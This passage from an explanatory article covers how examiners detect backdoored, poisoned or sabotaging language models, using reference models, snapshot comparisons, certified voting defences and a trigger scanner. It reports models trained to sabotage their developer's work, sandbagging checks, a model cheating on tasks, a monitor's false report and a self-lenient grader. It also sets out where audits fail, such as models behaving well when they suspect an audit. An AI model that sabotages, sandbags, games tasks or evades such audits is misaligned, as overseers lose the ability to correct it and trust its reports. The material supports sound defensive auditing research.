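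Some specialised collections are largely separate from general web corpora. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages and PDF files, 88% of documents had no likely match in the comparison datasets. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* found almost no overlap between Arabic web crawls and a collection of PDF files. But a reference trained only on academic German would be a poor match for a general assistant, so such collections are more useful as additions to a mixed corpus.

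If the text is split among references of the suspect's size, training all of them takes roughly as much computation as one full run, but each is trained on only a fraction of the text and will be less capable. A second full run on separate data would avoid that loss of capability but take much more computation per reference.

### Voting over separate parts

Splitting can also give a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) presents a defence for classifiers that works in three steps:

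1. A hash function, a fixed rule that depends only on the content of a training example, assigns each example to one of *k* parts.
2. The developer trains one classifier on each part.
3. The classifiers vote on every new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. If *v₁* classifiers choose the winning answer and *v₂* choose the runner-up, an attacker who adds or removes *r* examples can't change the result as long as

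*r < (v₁ − v₂) / 2*

The gap is divided by two because moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces it by two. If 70 of 100 classifiers choose one answer and 20 choose the next, the result is safe against any 24 such changes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool the classifiers if they were trained on clean data.

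An examiner could use the vote as a reference, because a small number of poisoned documents provably cannot change its answer. If the suspect model disagrees with a large majority, the examiner has reason to investigate. The examiner still needs a prompt that contains the trigger.

Such a guarantee severely limits the size of each language model. Protecting against 250 added documents requires a gap of more than 500 votes, and therefore at least 501 models even if they all agree. Dividing 10 trillion tokens among them leaves about 20 billion each, enough for a model with 1 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Souly and colleagues used at every model size. Protecting against 2,500 documents would require 5,001 models with about 100 million parameters each, which are far too weak to check the work of a modern assistant.

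*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence can improve much on this trade-off. Under the conjecture, if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to get an answer right and the training set has *N* examples, the largest number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is roughly proportional to *N/n*. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data comes within a constant factor of that limit. Language models need a lot of text to become useful, so *n* is large and the tolerable amount of poison is small.

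The guarantee is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a single document can take over a model. If taking over each of the 501 models required about 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would need more than 60,000 documents to take over 251 models and overturn a unanimous vote. That estimate is based on one simple backdoor and is not a proof, but it suggests that far fewer models might give useful protection in practice.

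Later work improves the guarantee by training more models. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), the developer splits the data into *kd* small parts and copies each part into *d* of *kd* larger sets. Each classifier still learns from about 1/*k* of the data, but there are *d* times as many classifiers to train. *Deep Partition Aggregation* also has a variant in which every classifier uses all the data without the labels. This variant protects only against false labels and assumes that the unlabelled data are trustworthy, which is in doubt for web text.

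Voting suits questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a program contains a known kind of security hole. If hundreds of models were asked to write the program, each would write a different one, so there would be no majority answer to compare with the suspect model's. The models could vote on each next token instead, but where several tokens are reasonable the votes would be split, and the guarantee would weaken as the gap between the top two vote counts narrowed.

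## What can be done with the largest models

People who examine a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models of its time, can rarely choose the reference they would like, because they are limited to existing models they have permission to use.

### Who has which reference

Training a large model produces many saved versions, called *snapshots* or *checkpoints*. The developer has all of them, along with the pretrained base model and the company's earlier models, while outsiders usually have much less.

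| Examiner | References within reach | What the examiner can compare |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own snapshots, base model and earlier models | Weights, activations and outputs |
| An outside tester working with the developer | Sometimes a version without safety training | Usually outputs only |
| A customer | Other companies' models, through their interfaces | Finished answers, sometimes with a few token probabilities |
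| A rival developer | Its own models, which may be equally capable | Finished answers from the suspect |
| Anyone examining an openly released model | Often its parent, and other open models | Weights, activations and outputs |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that outside evaluators may receive a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. Having both helps a tester determine whether that training caused a behaviour, but the two versions share a base model and would share anything planted in it. Products with different names can also be the same model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a customer who compared them would learn about the safeguards.

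Independently trained models of equal ability belong to competing companies. An auditor can buy access to several companies' interfaces and compare the answers, as CrowdStrike did. Comparing the models' internals would require the companies to cooperate. A crosscoder needs only recorded activations, which each company could produce on its own machines, but activations reveal so much about a model that a company may not want a rival to have them.

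### What Anthropic has compared

Anthropic's system cards for new models describe several comparisons between snapshots. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers studied how *post-training*, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, had changed the model internally. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot and confirmed that it worked about as well on others. They then ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on eight sets of text, and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activation had changed.

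Several of the sets contained scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among the ten that had increased most on these sets. In one set the researchers measured only the prompts, so the increase there could not have come from the model writing that it suspected a test. These features barely changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

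The ranking was also very noisy. On that same set, the feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first, but features for word fragments and for colons in a data format ranked third and sixth. A person had to pick out the features that mattered.

Anthropic followed this up by amplifying the logit differences between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4. This made the newer model more likely to say it was being tested, often earlier in its answer. The researchers also suppressed 14 internal directions that might represent awareness of testing, including four features from the comparison. Without this suppression, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of its answers to 100 prompts that tempted it to misbehave, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions raised misbehaviour to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random features left it at zero. Sonnet 4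 misbehaved about 11% of the time.

The comparison helped identify an internal change that affects behaviour in a frontier model. But the researchers already knew that the model had begun to mention tests more often during training, and they had suitable prompts. An examiner looking for an unknown backdoor would have neither advantage, and the early snapshot would also contain any behaviour planted during pretraining.

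Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to a similar analysis of Opus 4.5 and reports another for Opus 4.6, using several post-training snapshots. Most of the notable changes matched the aims of the training. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty, as did features for scepticism about supernatural claims on tests of flattery. One feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across many kinds of test, and the card does not explain why. Anthropic found nothing particularly concerning.

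In the same card, Anthropic uses snapshots to look for sandbagging. If a model learned during training to hide a dangerous ability, later snapshots might score worse than earlier ones. Anthropic looked for tasks on which an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later one's 70th-percentile score, and found eight among about 200. On three of the eight, later snapshots scored worse because they refused the questions, while a version without harmlessness training answered them well. For two others, on chemical, biological or nuclear topics, Anthropic had no clear explanation but judged the drop to be harmless variation. This check would miss an ability that the model hid in every snapshot.

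Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview used the pretrained base model as the reference. Researchers cut off transcripts just before the finished model had done something wrong and let both models continue. The finished model cheated on tasks and took unrequested actions more often than the base model, but it was somewhat less often deceptive or destructive. The base model's rates are an uncertain baseline because it had not been trained to work as an agent and the transcripts may already have nudged it towards misbehaviour.

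The researchers had difficulty explaining these changes through features. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training, so a feature could be equally active in both models and still influence them differently. A comparison that ranks features only by their activity can miss such differences. In some cases, they made more progress by searching the training data for phrases from the unwanted behaviour, which requires access to that data.

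The internal analysis in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card uses a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns an activation into a written description. An investigating agent based on Claude looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written, such as when a description identified something as made up but the model's text did not. All the activations came from one early snapshot. This method does not compare two models, so it needs no reference, but it would not reveal a planted behaviour in transcripts where the behaviour was inactive. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose card also has a section on internal analysis, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

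### The audit of three saboteurs

None of these cards tests whether the examiners would notice a planted behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran such a test on Anthropic's audit. They started from a version of Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of the company's internal work and trained three models to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data. They did not train the models to hide the sabotage. The test also included two benign models, the starting model and a version of it trained on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow.

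An automated auditor based on Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which were saboteurs. Reading every transcript at one a minute would have taken 35 hours, so he concentrated on those the automated auditor had scored as most concerning. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company at over 97%, and the chance for each benign model at under 50%.

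Working alone, the automated auditor identified only the most blatant saboteur. It usually scored individual acts of sabotage correctly, but these acts disappeared in averages and summaries of thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour.

Treutlein and colleagues describe no comparison of weights, activations or logits. They compared models only through the auditor's scores, and their results show how much the choice of reference matters. Two of the three saboteurs had average scores no worse than those of the benign models, one of which was their parent, so comparing average scores with the parent's would have missed them. A comparison with the ordinary released Sonnet 4.5 would have flagged all three saboteurs, but also raised false alarms on both benign models.

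The result is weak evidence about how often the audit would wrongly flag a harmless model. An audit that wrongly flagged 60% of harmless models would still clear two in a row 16% of the time. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, because they sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic and some stated their aim in their private reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues expect much more difficulty with a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or one that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

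### What a comparison costs

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token it reads. *Active parameters* are the ones it uses for a given token. Training takes about six operations, because it also has to work out how to change each weight. For a model with a trillion active parameters,

*reading 100 million tokens: 2 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 2 × 10²⁰ operations*

*pretraining on 20 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations*

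Pretraining a second model therefore costs 300,000 times as much as reading the same 100 million tokens with two existing ones.

A large feature dictionary adds to the cost of reading. Sonnet 4.5's dictionary had a feature numbered 1,016,802, so it probably contained more than a million features. A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each of the two models, so a million features require about 66 billion weights if each activation vector has 16,384 numbers. Larger dictionaries also need more text. Jiralerspong and Bricken used about 760 token pairs per feature, and the table uses the same ratio, assuming a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

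| Task | Operations | Share of a pretraining run | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 100 million tokens with two models | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1/300,000 | $560 |
| Train a crosscoder with 1 million features, including the reading | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1/36,000 | $4,600 |
| Train a crosscoder with 10 million features, including the reading | 6 × 10²² | 1/2,000 | $84,000 |
| Pretrain a second model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1 | $167 million |

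Real projects would need more compute, because engineers have to test settings and repeat failed runs. Storing one layer's activations for the million-feature crosscoder would take about 25 terabytes per model. Because results vary between runs, an examiner should plan for several crosscoders, but even ten runs with 10 million features each would use only about half a percent of the compute needed to pretrain a second model. A developer comparing its own snapshots can reuse one dictionary instead of training crosscoders, as Anthropic did.

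Paying people to check flagged features may cost more than the chips. In the comparison of Llama with Qwen, Claude flagged 251 of the features reserved for Qwen in a crosscoder with 131,072 features in total. At the same rate, a million features would produce about 1,900 flags. If a person needed half an hour to read the texts behind each flagged feature and try steering with it, the checks would take about 960 hours. At $100 an hour, they would cost $96,000, about twenty times the cost of the chips. With 10 million features, the checks would cost nearly $1 million and take one person more than five years.

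Language models can do some of this checking, but the saboteur audit is a warning against relying on their summaries.

### Smaller references

An organisation that can't afford a second frontier model could train a small one. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which would cost $17,000 under the same assumptions. Together, a hundred such models would cost 1% as much as the large one, and each could learn from different, carefully selected data.

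Small references are useful where the right behaviour is easy. A small model with some training in terminal commands can list the files in a folder without downloading a script from an unknown server. If a frontier model downloads such a script whenever a certain company's name appears in a file path, the disagreement is informative even though the small model is far less capable. Disagreement is also informative when the frontier model suddenly produces gibberish or unexpectedly changes language.

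Small reference models are less useful on hard tasks. Suppose an honest frontier model makes a serious mistake in 10% of difficult programs, and sabotage raises this to 15%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 700 programs from each model, and the reference would have to be as skilled as an honest version of the suspect. A small model that fails on 40% of the programs can't serve as that baseline. It also can't show that the suspect is hiding an ability, because the small model lacks that ability too. Earlier snapshots of the suspect are better for both purposes if they don't share the planted behaviour. Comparison with a weak reference can also miss misconduct when the reference itself complies with harmful requests, as in the secret-loyalty experiments.

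A developer can also train small models on the suspect's own data and test them as cheaper suspects rather than use them as clean references. Before paying for the large run, the developer might find poison like that of the gibberish backdoor, which worked at every model size. These tests could miss more demanding behaviours, such as the file-path backdoor in the agent study, which seldom worked in the smallest model.

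### A scanner that needs no reference

Microsoft researchers published a scanner for backdoors in February 2026, in a paper called *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It needs the suspect's files but no second model, and it doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples, and works roughly as follows:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects many continuations. Some of these contain memorised training text.
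2. It looks for fragments that recur in this text.
3. It inserts the fragments into ordinary prompts and measures their effect. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and largely ignore the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much less varied.
4. It reports the fragments with the strongest effects as likely triggers.

The third step is essential because a harmless model can also generate a trigger phrase from its training data, as Petrowitsch and colleagues found. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often activates a backdoor too. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response, and in five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would get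 the same result about one time in 18. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters.

Because the scanner uses no reference, it could in principle find a plant that every available model shares, which comparison would miss. But its test models had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up a large share of the data. A few hundred poisoned documents among trillions of tokens of pretraining text may be much harder to extract.

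Microsoft's researchers say that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and that it can miss other kinds of trigger, such as those inserted to identify a model's owner. It can't examine a model that is available only through a company's interface. It would probably miss a secret loyalty that depends on a condition such as "the user holds extreme views and supports a certain politician", because there is no fixed string to recover. It is also not designed to find behaviours that are always active, such as a slight preference for one company's products, which a comparison with a clean reference could reveal.

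An examiner could combine the two approaches by inserting the scanner's candidate triggers into prompts for both the suspect and a reference. A candidate that changes only the suspect's behaviour deserves a closer look.

### Guarding against insiders

The hardest attacker to guard against is an employee who can alter a frontier model during training, for instance to give it a secret loyalty. That employee may also be able to alter the snapshots that would serve as references. A developer can make this harder by recording a *cryptographic hash* of each snapshot, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and giving it to an outside organisation. The hash can prove that nobody altered the snapshot afterwards, but not that it was free of tampering when the developer saved it.

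A company could have two teams post-train the same base model, with separate data, software and staff, and make sure that no one can change both resulting models. Post-training twice would cost much less than pretraining twice, and a loyalty added by a member of one team would show up as a difference between the two models.

Comparing two models that separate teams trained from the same base doesn't protect against a plant in the base model, or against an executive with authority over both teams who has the same behaviour planted in each model. Both models could also pick up a trait from an older model if the teams trained on its transcripts. Anthropic, for example, initialised Opus 4.6's behaviour with reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. Using separate data would also produce many harmless differences that somebody would have to check, and a company in a hurry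 may be unwilling to pay for a second model that it never intends to sell.

A government or large company could use models from different developers and require two of them to agree before taking an important action. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 2% chance of delivering a compromised model. The chance that at least one model is compromised is 5.9%, but the chance that at least two are is 0.12%. If any one model can act alone, however, adding suppliers increases the risk.

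That calculation assumes the models are independent, which is its weakest assumption. The suppliers may have trained on the same poisoned pages, and their models often make the same mistakes. Models without planted behaviours also disagree about open-ended work, so the customer would need people to resolve many harmless disagreements. If one supplier's model is much more capable than the others, the others may be unable to check its hardest work, and the customer may be tempted to overrule them. Sending the same confidential material to three companies also increases the risk of a leak.

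**Independently sourced audit tools.** A compromised model that helps to audit its successors could corrupt the audit, much as Ken Thompson's altered compiler could corrupt the tools that might have exposed it. In the saboteur test, the auditing agent and the human judge both came from the company that had made the models. Even the benign starting model once gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. In a separate test for the Mythos 5.1 card, the model graded bad behaviour slightly more leniently when told that Claude was responsible, by about 0.1 points out of 10. An insider could plant a much larger bias.

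An auditor could instead use another developer's model to read transcripts and describe features. The developer being audited could run an open model on its own machines to keep its data confidential, but the best open model may be too weak to recognise subtle sabotage. A competitor's strongest model might do better, but using it through an interface would reveal the transcripts to the competitor. Either model could have a planted behaviour of its own, but this would defeat the audit only if it made the model conceal the suspect model's behaviour.

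Outsiders also know less about where to look. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteur models on real records of work inside Anthropic, and the sabotage appeared mainly in that kind of work. An independent auditor without such records might test the model on thousands of realistic tasks from other companies and see almost nothing wrong. Giving the auditor the records would help, but the insider might be the person who decides which ones to hand over.
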